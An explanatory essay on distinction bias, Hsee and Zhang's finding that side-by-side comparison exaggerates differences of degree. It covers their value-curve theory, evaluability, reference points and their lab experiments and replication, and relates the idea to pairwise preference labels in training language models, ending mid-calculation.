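# Distinction bias: why side-by-side comparison mispredicts satisfaction with a single option

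## Comparing two options and living with one

Distinction bias is the tendency of people comparing options side by side to overestimate how much a difference between them will matter once they live with only one. The behavioural scientists Christopher Hsee and Jiao Zhang named the effect in *Distinction Bias* (2004), with everyday decisions in mind, such as which job to take or which house to buy. A similar problem may arise for AI systems, because developers train them partly on records of which of two answers a judge preferred.

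To illustrate the effect, Hsee and Zhang retell a story that Hsee had published four years earlier. A man is choosing between two models of high-end loudspeakers at the same price. One looks good and suits his furniture, while the other is ugly and doesn't suit it. The salesperson encourages him to compare the sound in a soundproof audition room. He listens carefully and finds that the ugly pair sounds slightly but distinctly better, so he buys it. Soon after he gets the speakers home, their looks annoy him so much that he moves them to the basement.

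Hsee and Zhang think that the small difference in sound, clear in the shop, probably didn't matter to him at home, and that he would probably have been happier with the other pair. They are right to be cautious, because he never lived with the good-looking speakers and nobody knows how he would have felt about them. He may instead have underrated how much ugliness would bother him. The anecdote can't settle that, but it does separate comparing two options from living with one, the distinction on which the whole subject depends.

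### Joint and separate evaluation

In the audition room, the man was in joint evaluation, judging two options with both in front of him. At home he was in separate evaluation (also called "single evaluation" in the 2004 paper), experiencing one option with no explicit alternative in view. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) defines both modes and gives everyday examples. Most people who want a new car compare several before choosing one. Academics mostly decide on research projects one at a time. A house hunter may do both, first comparing the houses on the market and then, after rejecting them all, considering each new one as it appears.

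Joint and separate evaluation are the ends of a continuum. The house hunter who views a single house today still remembers last week's. The owner of the ugly speakers may remember the pair he rejected, or may have a neighbour who bought it, a complication that Hsee and colleagues raise. Experimenters get the purest separate evaluation by giving different options to different people, none of whom knows that an alternative exists. If the same people judge the options one after another, their evaluation becomes partly joint, because they can remember the first option when they judge the second.

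Hsee and Zhang acknowledge in a footnote that people in separate evaluation still make comparisons, typically with a natural zero point or an implicit norm. A man who has only ever seen one pair of speakers in his living room has some idea of what speakers ought to look like, but no specific alternative to compare them with. The argument therefore assumes only that people are usually closer to joint evaluation when they are choosing and closer to separate evaluation when they are using what they chose.

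Researchers knew well before 2004 that the two modes can produce opposite judgments. Hsee and colleagues trace the first demonstration to a 1992 experiment by Bazerman, Loewenstein and White, in which participants read about two neighbours dividing the money (or the tax bill) from a vacant lot between their houses. They took one neighbour's side and judged possible settlements. One settlement gave them $600 and the neighbour $800, and another gave each side $500. When participants saw the two together, 75% found the first more acceptable, since it paid them more. When they rated settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split more acceptable.

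### Predicting, choosing and enjoying

The experiment doesn't show whether either of those two verdicts is mistaken, because both are opinions about how acceptable a settlement is. Calling a judgment mistaken requires something to check it against, and for that Hsee and Zhang use a vocabulary that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman developed with various co-authors.

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, distinguish two meanings of "utility". Decision utility is the weight an outcome carries in a person's decisions, and economists infer it from people's choices. Experienced utility is how pleasant or unpleasant the outcome is for the person who has it, which is roughly what Jeremy Bentham meant by the word in the eighteenth century. They also define predicted utility, a person's beliefs about the experienced utility of an outcome.

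One example is a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters. The one on the right works normally, and the one on the left gives him an electric shock when he takes out the toast. He gasps and pulls back his hand, so the shock plainly hurts. By the next morning he has forgotten it and doesn't care which toaster he uses. The toasters have equal decision utility, since he chooses between them indifferently, but very different experienced utility when he uses them. An economist who watched only his choices would not detect that difference.

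Kahneman and colleagues reject two standard reasons economists gave for leaving experienced utility alone, which were that nobody can observe it and that choices already reveal it because rational people choose whatever they will enjoy most. People's reports of pleasure and pain vary with sugar solutions and electric shocks in an orderly way that is similar from person to person, much as their reports of warmth and loudness do. The analysis applies only where somebody has separately judged that experience is the right measure of an outcome. Often it isn't the only right measure, since a person may buy a product for reasons other than enjoying it. Where it is, experienced utility can be called experienced satisfaction, meaning how good an option feels to the person who has it, as that person reports it during or after use.

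People also sometimes choose something other than what they expect to enjoy most. Hsee and Zhang mention a study in which participants considered a small heart-shaped chocolate and a large cockroach-shaped one. Most said they would choose the large one, but most also said they would enjoy the small one more. Distinction bias is a different failure because the prediction itself is wrong, so a person who follows it chooses badly.

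Hsee and Zhang claim that people who judge options jointly predict a bigger difference in experience than the options will make to someone who has only one of them. Their opening example is a woman with two job offers, an interesting job at $60,000 a year and a tedious one at $70,000. When she compares the salaries, the extra $10,000 looks important. Once she is in either job, she mostly has one salary to consider, and it feels decent. But if she takes the tedious job, she will feel the tedium every day, whether or not she remembers the other offer. Hsee and Zhang expect her to overpredict what the money will do for her happiness and to be much less wrong about the work. They derive this contrast from two value curves, one for judging options jointly and one for judging an option alone. If she takes the tedious job because of her prediction, she may be making a mischoice, one that leaves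 her less happy than she could have been.

This goes further than the finding about the neighbours. In that experiment, people who saw both settlements gave different answers from people who saw only one, but they were answering a different question. Nobody asked them to predict how anyone would feel about one settlement alone. Hsee and Zhang make the same point about the earlier research in general, including Hsee's own. People responded differently in joint evaluation, but there was no ground for calling their responses biased. When joint evaluators have to forecast how someone will feel in separate evaluation, however, the forecast can be right or wrong.

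The two authors borrow a pair of terms from Kahneman and others to mark the difference. An internal inconsistency is a shift in people's preferences caused by something that shouldn't matter, and it shows that preferences are unstable. A substantive inconsistency is a failure to choose what is best for oneself. Distinction bias is a substantive inconsistency, which is harder to establish because a researcher must measure the experience as well as collect two sets of opinions.

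### Two answers for the judge, one for the user

Developers first train chatbots and other language models on enormous amounts of text. At that stage the models can continue a passage but are not very good at answering questions. Developers then train them further, partly on people's preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the method, describes three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect judgments of its answers and use them to train a second model, the reward model. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

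Most of the judgments are comparisons. A judge reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one, and the record of that choice is called a pairwise label. In some interfaces, judges also rate how much better it is. In early work at the AI company Anthropic, judges marked their preference on an eight-point scale, but the researchers reduced each mark to a winner and a loser before training on it. Developers could instead collect ratings of single answers shown alone, say from 1 to 5, but Lambert reports that training on relative judgments is the common practice. Comparison is attractive partly because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. But a pairwise label shows only which answer the judge preferred, and both answers may be wrong.

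The reward model turns these verdicts into numbers. Training adjusts it to score the winning answer higher than the losing answer to the same prompt, usually using the Bradley–Terry model. It can then score a single answer without a comparison, and further training adjusts the language model to produce answers that score higher.

Preference training is now only one part of how developers finish a model. In mathematics and other fields where a program can check the answer, they can reward correctness directly. Preferences matter most for qualities that are hard to specify, such as tone, format and level of detail. Developers use both people and language models, called AI judges, to compare answers. Lambert notes that the balance of human and AI labels behind the latest models is unknown.

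Like the customer in the loudspeaker shop, a judge compares two answers, while the user usually sees only one. Lambert prints two replies to a question about how to sleep better, to show how formatting has changed. The short one recommends a regular bedtime, no caffeine late in the day and a quiet, dark room. The long one has headings, a list for tonight and another for every day, remarks about morning light, and advice to see a clinician if the trouble persists. If a judge had to choose between them, everything the short answer leaves out would be obvious. A user who received only the short answer might be content with it, but might also have needed the advice about the clinician.

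ChatGPT occasionally shows users two responses to the same question and asks which they prefer. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) study how to learn from these choices. They argue that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions, but that nobody checks whether they judge carefully. They model the chance that a user picks the first answer as ½ + η(*p* − ½), where *p* is the share of all people who would prefer that answer and η is the user's attentiveness. A user with η = 0 picks at random, while one with η = 1 picks the first answer with probability *p*. Their method estimates η for each user and discards the labels from inattentive users.

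That remedy is sensible for noise, but it doesn't correct distinction bias, which can affect even attentive people. The man in the audition room listened carefully, and comparing the two options made the small difference in sound seem important to him. Similarly, a user with η = 1 is still in joint evaluation when the two answers appear, and will normally return to separate evaluation for the next question.

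The analogy is imperfect because the loudspeaker buyer was choosing for himself, whereas the judge of an AI answer is often not its user. According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the datasets for the most popular language models. Outsiders know little about these workers. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis by Chalkidis which found that reports on major models virtually stopped describing annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022. Many of these judges don't consult their own taste at all. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) notes that preference labelling often uses an external rubric, although the study's own 3,603 annotators, hired in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, were told to go by their own opinions.

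A worker who applies a rubric isn't predicting anybody's satisfaction. If there is a forecast here, the developer makes it, by treating the label as evidence of what users will value. The analogy can still apply, because Hsee and Zhang explicitly extend their theory to people who choose on behalf of others, such as lawyers acting for clients or policymakers for constituents. The usual explanations for poor choices in such cases are that the agent has different tastes or ulterior motives. Hsee and Zhang argue that a well-meaning agent with the same tastes can still choose badly, because the agent compares the options and the other person doesn't. If AI labels turn out to suit users poorly, it would therefore be hard to tell whether the reason is the comparison or just that the judges are different people with different instructions.

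Even if people rank AI answers differently side by side than alone, pairwise labels may not misstate the value of answers that users see one at a time, because the side-by-side ranking could still predict users' satisfaction at least as well. And if comparison does mispredict satisfaction, training on comparisons may still do users no harm. The loudspeaker buyer was right about which pair sounded better. His mistake was in how much weight he gave sound relative to looks, and if the two pairs had looked the same, his comparison would have led him to the right purchase.

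## The theory of when comparison exaggerates a difference

The loudspeaker buyer gave sound too much weight relative to looks, so a theory of his mistake has to explain why comparison exaggerates some differences more than others. Hsee and Zhang explain this with two value curves, which show how good each possible value of one attribute, such as salary or house size, seems to people.

### Two value curves

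The curve for joint evaluation is *J*(*x*), where *x* is a value of the attribute and more is better. People who see several values side by side can easily tell them apart and judge which are more desirable, so *J* rises steeply and smoothly.

Hsee and Zhang think that for most attributes, people have no precise idea how good an isolated value is. People judge it good if it is above some reference point and bad if it is below. The curve for separate evaluation, *S*(*x*), is therefore close to a step, steep at the reference point and nearly flat on either side. Someone who wins $2,000 in a casino is pleased, but someone who wins $4,000 is probably not much more pleased unless they also have the smaller sum in mind.

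The curves leave out loss aversion. Losses tend to hurt more than equal gains please, so strictly the curves should be steeper on the negative side, but the argument holds without this adjustment.

*S* may be crude partly because satisfaction is a feeling. Hsee and Zhang note that the more people rely on feeling rather than calculation, the closer *S* comes to a pure step. *When Is More Better?* also names reliance on feeling as a cause of insensitivity to magnitude, along with separate evaluation and difficulty in judging a value alone. *Affect as an Ordinal System of Utility Assessment* argues that feelings mostly rank things rather than measure them. If so, a person with one option and only a vague norm to rank it against can't feel much beyond "better than the norm" or "worse than the norm".

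Hsee and Zhang then assume that predictions and choices usually follow *J*, while experience usually follows *S*. People who are comparing options don't spontaneously correct for the later switch to *S*, so they predict their future satisfaction from *J*.

### The size and direction of the error

Take two values of an attribute, *x*₁ and a better one, *x*₂. The error in predicting the difference between them is

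*E* = [*J*(*x*₂) − *J*(*x*₁)] − [*S*(*x*₂) − *S*(*x*₁)].

Here *J*(*x*₂) − *J*(*x*₁) is the difference in satisfaction that people predict while comparing, and *S*(*x*₂) − *S*(*x*₁) is the difference in satisfaction between people who each have only one of the values. A positive *E* means people have overpredicted the difference, which is distinction bias, and a negative *E* means they have underpredicted it. Hsee and Zhang state their rule in terms of slopes, which is equivalent because *E* is positive whenever *J* rises more than *S* between the two values.

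As an invented example, suppose the reference point is zero, *J*(*x*) is *x*, and *S*(*x*) is 3 for any *x* above zero and −3 for any *x* below zero.

| Values compared | Predicted difference | Experienced difference | *E* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| −1 and 1 | 2 | 6 | −4 |
| −4 and 4 | 8 | 6 | 2 |

Hsee and Zhang propose that people comparing options tend to overpredict quantitative differences but not qualitative ones. They illustrate this rule with two pairs of values. The difference between 2 and 4 is quantitative because both values lie on the same side of zero. *S* is flat between them, and people overpredict the difference. The values −1 and 1 differ qualitatively because they lie on opposite sides of zero. *S* jumps between them, and people don't overpredict the difference.

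Hsee and Zhang claim only that people are unlikely to overpredict a qualitative difference, and the pair −4 and 4 is an exception. The difference crosses the reference point, but people overpredict it because the values are so far apart that *J* rises by more than the step in *S*. Whether people overpredict a qualitative difference depends on how large the step is compared with the rise in *J*, and the theory doesn't specify the size of either.

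They also suspect that people can underpredict the difference between two values that straddle the reference point but lie close together compared with the other values being considered. A gambler comparing a $5 loss, a $5 win and a $4,000 win may think the first two are much alike, even though on its own the first would feel like losing and the second like winning.

The subtraction makes sense only if a point of happiness means the same on both curves. It may not, because people who rate several options at once may spread out their answers just to show that they have noticed the differences. *J* also has to be a forecast of *S*, which it isn't if people predict how it would feel to earn $60,000 and know about a $70,000 offer.

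Hsee and Zhang use the terms "quantitative" and "qualitative" to describe differences, not attributes. The return on an investment is a number, but the difference between making money and losing it is qualitative. So is the difference between a job with health insurance and one without it.

### From a wrong prediction to a wrong choice

When options differ on only one attribute, distinction bias doesn't lead anyone to the wrong one. Both curves rise, or at worst *S* stays level, so the value that looks better in comparison is never worse alone. If the woman's two job offers differ only in salary, she will take the $70,000 and be right to, even if she exaggerates how much the extra money will do for her. The exaggeration hurts her only if she gives up something else to get the money.

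In her actual choice she does give something up, because the better-paid job is tedious. The numbers below are invented, and adding them assumes that her overall satisfaction is the sum of her satisfaction with the salary and with the work.

| | Predicted while comparing | Experienced alone |
|---|---|---|
| Salary of $70,000 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Salary of $60,000 | 4 | 5 |
| Tedious work | −1 | −1 |
| Interesting work | 1 | 1 |
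| **Tedious job at $70,000** | **6** | **4.5** |
| **Interesting job at $60,000** | **5** | **6** |

While comparing, she expects the higher salary to add 3 points, but it adds only half a point, so *E* for salary is 2.5. She correctly expects the tedious work to be worth 2 points less. She takes the tedious job because she predicts a total of 6 from it and 5 from the other job, but she ends up with 4.5 when the other job would have given her 6.

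This result depends on how much the work matters. Let *q* be the difference in happiness between interesting and tedious work, and suppose she predicts it correctly. She will choose the tedious job if *q* is less than 3, the difference she predicts from the salaries. But she will be happier in the interesting job if *q* is more than 0.5, the difference the salaries really make. She therefore chooses wrongly only when *q* is between 0.5 and 3, a range of 2.5, which equals her error about the salaries. If *q* were 4, she would correctly choose the interesting job despite making the same error. If she also underpredicted the difference in work, the range would widen by that amount.

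Hsee and Zhang's general condition has the same structure, with one option better on one attribute only in degree and the other better on a second attribute in quality. People choosing between them will lean towards the option that is better in degree, but people who live with just one will be happier with the other. The same reasoning applies to someone who gives up a 3,000-square-foot house within walking distance of work for a 4,000-square-foot house an hour's drive away. Hsee and Zhang say that the inconsistency "may" emerge, and the arithmetic above shows why they can't say that it always will.

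The arithmetic requires only that comparison exaggerate one difference more than the other. If it tripled both differences, the predicted totals would be further apart but in the same order. Hsee and Zhang pair a difference in quality with one in degree to predict, before anyone chooses, which attribute will get too much weight.

### How well people can judge a value alone

*S* isn't always a step. Its shape depends on evaluability, which is how easily a person can judge a value without anything to compare it with. Hsee and colleagues illustrate this with two business-school applicants who scored 610 and 590 on an admissions test. Judges who each see one applicant, and know only that higher is better, will rate the two much the same. If they learn that the average is 500, they will think both applicants are good, but if they learn that it is 600, they will think the first is good and the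 second is bad. If they know the best and worst possible scores, they can place any score between them.

Hsee and colleagues tested this on 294 college students, who rated the potential of a fictional foreign applicant named Jane from 0 to 10. Each student saw one score from an invented exam. The average ratings were as follows.

| What the students knew about the exam | 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
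|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average was 1,250 | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| Scores ran from 1,100 to 1,400 | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Students who knew nothing more rated all the scores almost the same, with no reliable difference between any two. Among those who knew the average, ratings rose by 1.69 points between scores of 1,200 and 1,300, but by less than half a point on either side. Students who knew the range distinguished between all the scores, but their ratings still changed most in the middle, perhaps because they took the midpoint for an average.

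Evaluability also explains why a ranking can flip between the two modes. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 112 students in Chicago what salary they would pay a programmer. One candidate had written 70 programs in a language called KY and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Students who saw both candidates offered the experienced one slightly more, about $33,200 against $31,200. Students who saw only one offered about $32,700 to the candidate with high grades and $26,800 to the experienced one. They could judge a grade average on its own, but had little sense of what 70 programs meant without seeing the other candidate's 10. When asked how clear an idea they had of what each number meant, on a scale from 1 to 4, they gave average ratings of 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for programs.

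Wong and Feldman (2025) partly replicated this result in *Choice Bracketing revisited*, with 896 Americans and salaries adjusted for inflation. People who saw only the candidate with high grades again offered more than people who saw only the experienced candidate, by about $10,000, or one step on the salary scale. People who saw both candidates offered them practically the same. Experience therefore counted for more when people compared the candidates, as the hypothesis requires, but not enough to reverse the ranking. In the original study, the preference for the experienced candidate among people who saw both was too small to be statistically reliable. Wong and Feldman suggest that tastes in programmers may have changed since the 1990s, or that the five-point grade scale confused people. They add that nobody knows which way of evaluating candidates led to the better hiring decision, since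 neither study measured what the employer was trying to achieve.

Hsee and colleagues describe another experiment, which changed evaluability directly. The 202 students considered two compact-disc players, one that held 5 discs and had a distortion of 0.003%, and one that held 20 discs and had a distortion of 0.01%. Students who saw both would pay more for the cleaner-sounding 5-disc player ($228 against $204), while students who saw only one would pay more for the 20-disc player ($256 against $212). Other students also learned that distortion on the market ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%. The reversal disappeared, and they would pay more for the 5-disc player whether they saw one or both. This is better evidence than the programmer study, because the products stayed the same and only the students' knowledge changed.

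Evaluability sets two limits on distinction bias. If people can't judge an attribute alone, *S* is flat everywhere and *E* equals the whole predicted difference. There is no reference point to cross, so comparison exaggerates every difference. If people can judge every value perfectly alone, *S* is the same as *J* and *E* is zero, even for differences of degree. School grades come close to this second limit: when Hsee and Zhang asked students how they would feel about getting an A, B, C or D, the two curves almost coincided. The quantitative–qualitative rule applies between these limits, where Hsee and Zhang think most attributes lie.

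Whether comparison exaggerates a difference depends on the person as well as the attribute. A traveller who understands what $50 is may still have no idea whether it's a good price for a hotel room in an unfamiliar country. A local hotelier would know, and an audio engineer would understand a distortion of 0.01% without explanation. The same comparison could therefore mislead a novice but not an expert. Hsee and Zhang's later *General Evaluability Theory* builds on this to specify when people are sensitive to differences in a value and when they mispredict that sensitivity. It also covers findings such as duration neglect, people's tendency to give little weight to how long an experience lasted.

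### Where is the reference point?

The theory's weak point is that a difference counts as quantitative only in relation to a reference point, and researchers often can't tell where that point is. In Hsee and Zhang's own example, the difference between returns of 2% and 20% looks quantitative because both are positive, but for an investor who knows that the market returned 11% and treats that as neutral, 2% is bad and 20% is good. Hsee and Zhang likewise treat the differences between the two salaries and between the two houses as quantitative unless a person has acquired a reference point that falls in between.

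That allowance is reasonable, but it could protect the theory from almost any result. A defender could call the difference between two salaries quantitative if people overpredicted it and claim there was a reference point at $65,000 if they didn't, so "quantitative" would mean little more than "overpredicted".

Some of Hsee and Zhang's classifications look like judgment calls. They treat the difference between walking to work and driving for an hour as qualitative, though both journeys can be measured in minutes. In one of their experiments, students imagined that 0, 80, 160 or 240 people had bought their book of poems. *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes* (Anvari, Olsen and colleagues, 2021) calls zero the "implicit reference point" here. That is a natural guess, but for a poet who had hoped to sell 100 copies, the qualitative difference would be between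 80 and 160.

Hsee and Zhang add in a footnote that an attribute may have several reference points. Each would add a step to *S*, and with enough steps *S* would rise much like *J*. This may be why grades are easy to judge alone, since students attach a separate meaning to each letter. But a researcher who can add reference points after seeing the data can fit any curve.

One way to avoid this is to supply the reference point. In the exam study, the researchers told some students that the average was 1,250, and the jump appeared where expected. *The Intricate Nature of Evaluability* (2026) reports two similar experiments, in which some participants learned a base rate to compare a number with. The base rate made their evaluations more sensitive to magnitude, and changing it showed that their evaluations depended heavily on where the number stood relative to it. The number's absolute size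 also had a separate effect, so people weren't just sorting values into good and bad. Neither set of experiments measured what it is like to live with an outcome, so they support the step in *S* as a description of judgment more than of satisfaction.

Where researchers can't supply a reference point, they could measure it by asking one group whether each value, seen alone, is good or bad. They would use those answers to classify the differences, and publish the classification before asking other groups for predictions and experiences. Hsee did part of this by using questions about grades and KY programs to measure evaluability separately from the salaries, but he asked them after the salary question.

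A third way is to derive the reference point from what a person knows. *Reference Points as Information* (Dean, Enke and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model in which people are unsure how much they value something but can often tell whether it is better or worse than something familiar, the reference point. Their estimate of its value starts as a compromise between their impression of it and what they expected beforehand. The estimate then rises if they learn that the thing is better than the reference point and falls if they learn that it is worse. As long as people can make this comparison fairly reliably, their valuations are too sensitive to differences near the reference point and not sensitive enough elsewhere, which is roughly the shape of *S*. The effect of the reference point disappears for people who know exactly what the thing is worth to them, much as the two curves merge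 for grades.

Dean and colleagues assume that in joint evaluation, each option serves as the other's reference point. This could explain why comparison exaggerates differences of degree. A $60,000 salary that seemed decent alone falls short when the reference point is a $70,000 offer.

The model also makes predictions about which reference point people will use when nobody supplies one. Dean and colleagues propose that it is whatever tells a person most about the value of the option at hand. In a simple case the candidates are the status quo, whose value the person knows exactly, and the typical outcome, whose value is less certain. The status quo is more informative if its value differs from the typical one by no more than about

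1.5 σₓ √ln(1 + 1.25 σ_A² / σₓ²),

where σₓ measures how much outcomes vary in value and σ_A how unsure the person is about the typical one. With invented values of 10 for both, the limit is about 13.5. If the person is much surer about the typical outcome, so that σ_A is only 2, the limit drops to about 3.3, and the typical outcome will more often be the reference point.

Distinction bias could be properly tested with two people who receive the same offers of $60,000 and $70,000, one earning $65,000 now and the other $45,000. Assume that current salary is the most informative comparison for both, and so serves as their reference point. The person earning $65,000 shouldn't overpredict the difference in satisfaction much, because one offer is below that salary and the other is above it. The person earning $45,000 should overpredict it, because both offers are well above the reference point.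 If both people exaggerated equally, that would be evidence against the quantitative–qualitative rule, and nobody could defend the rule by choosing a different reference point afterwards.

This model is awkward for Hsee and Zhang because it implies that the flat parts of *S* are mistakes and that comparison may bring people closer to the truth. It assumes that an option has a true value, and that someone who judges it alone underreacts to large differences because they are uncertain. Hsee and Zhang can reply that experienced satisfaction is the standard, so if $70,000 feels no better than $60,000 to the people who earn it, then it is no better for them. This reply works for chocolate and loudspeakers but is less convincing for things that benefit people without their noticing, such as a pension contribution.

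### Other reasons for choosing badly

People can mispredict their feelings without comparing anything. The impact bias is the tendency to overestimate how strongly or for how long an event will affect one's emotions. College football fans, for example, expect a game to affect their happiness for days, but it mostly doesn't. They focus on the game and forget everything else that will happen that week. People also underestimate their ability to adapt to events and explain them away.

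The impact bias is an error in predicting the level of satisfaction, while distinction bias is an error in predicting the difference in satisfaction between two options. If the woman with two offers overestimated her happiness in each job by 2 points, she would show the impact bias but still predict the difference between the jobs correctly. She could also be right about her average happiness across the two jobs and still exaggerate the difference between them.

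The other two tendencies that Hsee and Zhang discuss don't involve misprediction. One of them, lay rationalism, is the habit of overweighting attributes that seem like rational grounds for a decision, such as quantity and economic value. For example, people chose the cockroach-shaped chocolate even though they expected to enjoy it less.

Medium maximization is the habit of pursuing an immediate payoff, such as points or money, instead of what it will eventually bring. In one experiment, participants could do a short task for 60 points or a long task for 100. The points could be spent only on ice cream, with 60 points buying vanilla and 100 buying the same amount of pistachio. Most people chose the long task and got pistachio, though most said they preferred vanilla.

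Someone may take a tedious job at $70,000 over a more interesting one that pays less for several reasons. She may exaggerate how much happier the money will make her, think salary is a more rational basis for a career than interest, or pursue the money without asking what it is for. Her choice alone can't show which reason applies. If she predicts that she would be happier in the interesting job but takes the tedious one anyway, distinction bias didn't cause her choice. If she predicts that the tedious job will make her happier, distinction bias may be the cause, but confirming this would require finding out how happy people in each job actually are.

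## The laboratory experiments and their replication

Researchers can't randomly assign people tedious or interesting jobs to see who ends up happier, so Hsee and Zhang tested their theory with smaller tasks and scenarios. In their five experiments, people imagined book sales or grades, read lists of words, ate chocolate, or looked at pictures while listening to noise. In each experiment, some participants judged the options side by side, while others considered or experienced only one.

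Anvari and colleagues repeated the experiments on book sales and word lists with 824 participants from MTurk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. A replication atlas kept by FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research, lists this as the only attempt to repeat Hsee and Zhang's work and records its outcome as mixed.

### Selling a book of poems

In the first experiment, 249 American students imagined that they wrote poems as a hobby and were selling a book of them on campus. One group saw four scenarios together, in which 0, 80, 160 or 240 people had bought the book so far. Hsee and Zhang encouraged this group to compare the scenarios and asked its members how happy they would be in each, from 1 (extremely unhappy) to 9 (extremely happy). Four other groups saw one scenario each and answered on the same scale. The average answers were as follows:

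| Copies sold | Joint evaluation | Separate evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Students who imagined selling 80 copies, without seeing any other figure, were almost as happy as those who imagined selling 240. But students who saw 80 in a list with 160 and 240 expected selling 80 to make them unhappy.

Subtracting one row from the next gives the error *E* for each step in sales.

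| Sales compared | Difference in joint evaluation | Difference in separate evaluation | *E* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and 160 | 2.92 | 0.43 | 2.49 |
| 160 and 240 | 2.28 | 0.29 | 1.99 |
| 0 and 80 | 1.68 | 4.96 | −3.28 |

Students who compared the scenarios exaggerated the two differences of degree but not the difference between selling some books and selling none, as the theory predicts if selling nothing is the reference point. They underpredicted that third difference by more than 3 points. Anvari and colleagues found in 2021, nearly two decades later, that online workers who compared the scenarios also overpredicted the two differences of degree but not the difference between some sales and none.

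However, participants in both versions only imagined how they would feel about selling books, including those in separate evaluation, so the experiment compares two kinds of forecast. It demonstrates misprediction only if imagining a single outcome is a good guide to how people would feel if it happened.

The students who compared the scenarios may also have been predicting how it would feel to sell 80 copies while knowing that 240 was possible. Hsee and Zhang acknowledge this problem and dealt with it in the chocolate experiment by telling people that the other participants wouldn't know of the alternative.

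### Spacing answers along a scale

A more difficult objection concerns the rating scale. The joint answers run from 1.66 to 8.54, a range of 6.88 points, and the separate answers run from 2.18 to 7.86, a range of 5.68. Comparison widened the range by only 1.20 points and mainly moved the ratings of the two middle scenarios.

A student who has to rate four sales figures on one page might put the worst near the bottom of the scale, the best near the top, and the other two at equal intervals between them. Equal intervals from 1.66 to 8.54 would put 80 copies at 3.95 and 160 copies at 6.25. The average ratings were 3.34 and 6.26. The students may have been predicting how they would feel, but they may equally have been marking the order of the figures.

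Evenly spaced ratings would produce both main results. In separate evaluation, the gap between the ratings for 0 and 80 copies takes up most of the range. If joint evaluators divide a similar range into three roughly equal gaps, that gap has to shrink and the other two have to grow. The overprediction of the quantitative differences and the underprediction of the qualitative one would then be a single finding, which may be about how people fill in scales.

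The theory predicts much the same numbers. The joint curve is supposed to rise smoothly and the sales figures are evenly spaced, so sincere forecasts would also be spaced at roughly regular intervals. Uneven sales figures would separate the two explanations. Suppose the scenarios were 0, 80, 90 and 240 copies. Students who were merely spacing out their answers would still leave a couple of points between their ratings for 80 and 90, while students forecasting from a smooth curve would rate the two close together. Repeating the original design can't distinguish between the explanations, because people who space out their answers will presumably do so every time.

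The separate answers may also be misleading, because people may adjust the meaning of the scale to fit the one scenario they see. A student who sees only the 80-sales scenario might answer 7, meaning happy for an amateur who expected to sell a few copies to friends. Another who sees only the 240-sales scenario might also answer 7, with a more successful poet in mind. The same number would then stand for different feelings, and the separate curve would look flatter than it should.

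The grades experiment resolves part of this. It had the same design, with a professor's grade for the book in place of the sales figures, and its two curves almost coincided. So people who rate a single outcome do spread their answers out when they know what the outcome is worth, and the flat answers about sales aren't simply a result of each person rating only one thing. But the experiment can't show whether joint evaluators were spacing their answers, because a sincere forecast of feelings about A, B, C and D would probably be spaced out too.

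Seeing options together also does not always increase the difference people see between them. In the programmer study that Wong and Feldman repeated, comparison shrank the gap between the two salaries from 0.47 standard deviations to 0.05. However, each programmer was better in one respect, so participants had no obvious ranking to express. In the poem experiment, everyone could see that 240 sales were better than 160.

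### Reading lists of words

The word experiment used a real but very small task: reading a list of 10 or 25 words that were either negative, such as "hatred" and "loss", or positive, such as "love" and "win". Hsee and Zhang divided 360 American students into nine groups. One group compared all four versions of the task and predicted how they would feel after each. Four groups each did one version and reported how they felt. The other four groups each heard about only one version and predicted how they would feel after it, without doing it. Everyone used the same scale from 1 to 9.

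| Words on the list | Predicted in joint evaluation | Experienced |
|---|---|---|
| 25 negative | 3.33 | 4.64 |
| 10 negative | 4.00 | 4.62 |
| 10 positive | 6.03 | 6.69 |
| 25 positive | 6.73 | 6.27 |

People who compared the tasks thought 15 extra negative words would make them less happy and 15 extra positive words would make them happier, but neither happened among the students who read the words. Those who read 25 positive words were slightly less happy than those who read 10, though that difference could easily be chance. The people who compared the tasks also predicted a difference of 2.03 points between 10 negative words and 10 positive words, which was close to the real difference of 2.07.

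The students who predicted their feelings about a single task are the crucial control. Those who compared the tasks had also never done them, so either comparison or inexperience could explain a bad forecast. Maybe people who haven't read 25 gloomy words imagine that it is worse than reading 10. The control group hadn't read the words either, but had nothing to compare. If inexperience caused the error, their predictions should have resembled those of the group that compared tasks. Hsee and Zhang report that the predictions instead resembled the real experiences, which points to comparison as the cause. They judged the resemblance from a graph, without a statistical test.

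These answers also count against the simplest form of the spacing objection. The joint group used less than half the scale, and its averages weren't evenly spaced. The gap between negative and positive words was about three times as large as the gap between a short list and a long one. People may still have rated the short and long lists slightly further apart to show that they had noticed which was longer. That could explain the errors here, which were only 0.69 points for negative words and 1.12 for positive words, compared with 2 points or more in the poem experiment.

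The evidence for these small errors is also weaker than it looks. Hsee and Zhang found a statistically reliable difference between short and long lists in people's predictions, but not in their experiences. But each person in the joint group rated all four tasks, which makes small differences easy to detect. Different people did each task, so a real difference of the same size in their experiences could have gone unnoticed. *E* itself, the gap between the predicted and experienced differences, needs testing.

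The published statistics allow a rough version of that test. For positive words, the predicted difference was 0.70 with a standard error (the typical size of chance variation in an estimate) of about 0.15. The experienced difference was −0.42 with a standard error of about 0.34. The error is therefore

*E* = 0.70 − (−0.42) = 1.12, with a standard error of √(0.15² + 0.34²) ≈ 0.37.

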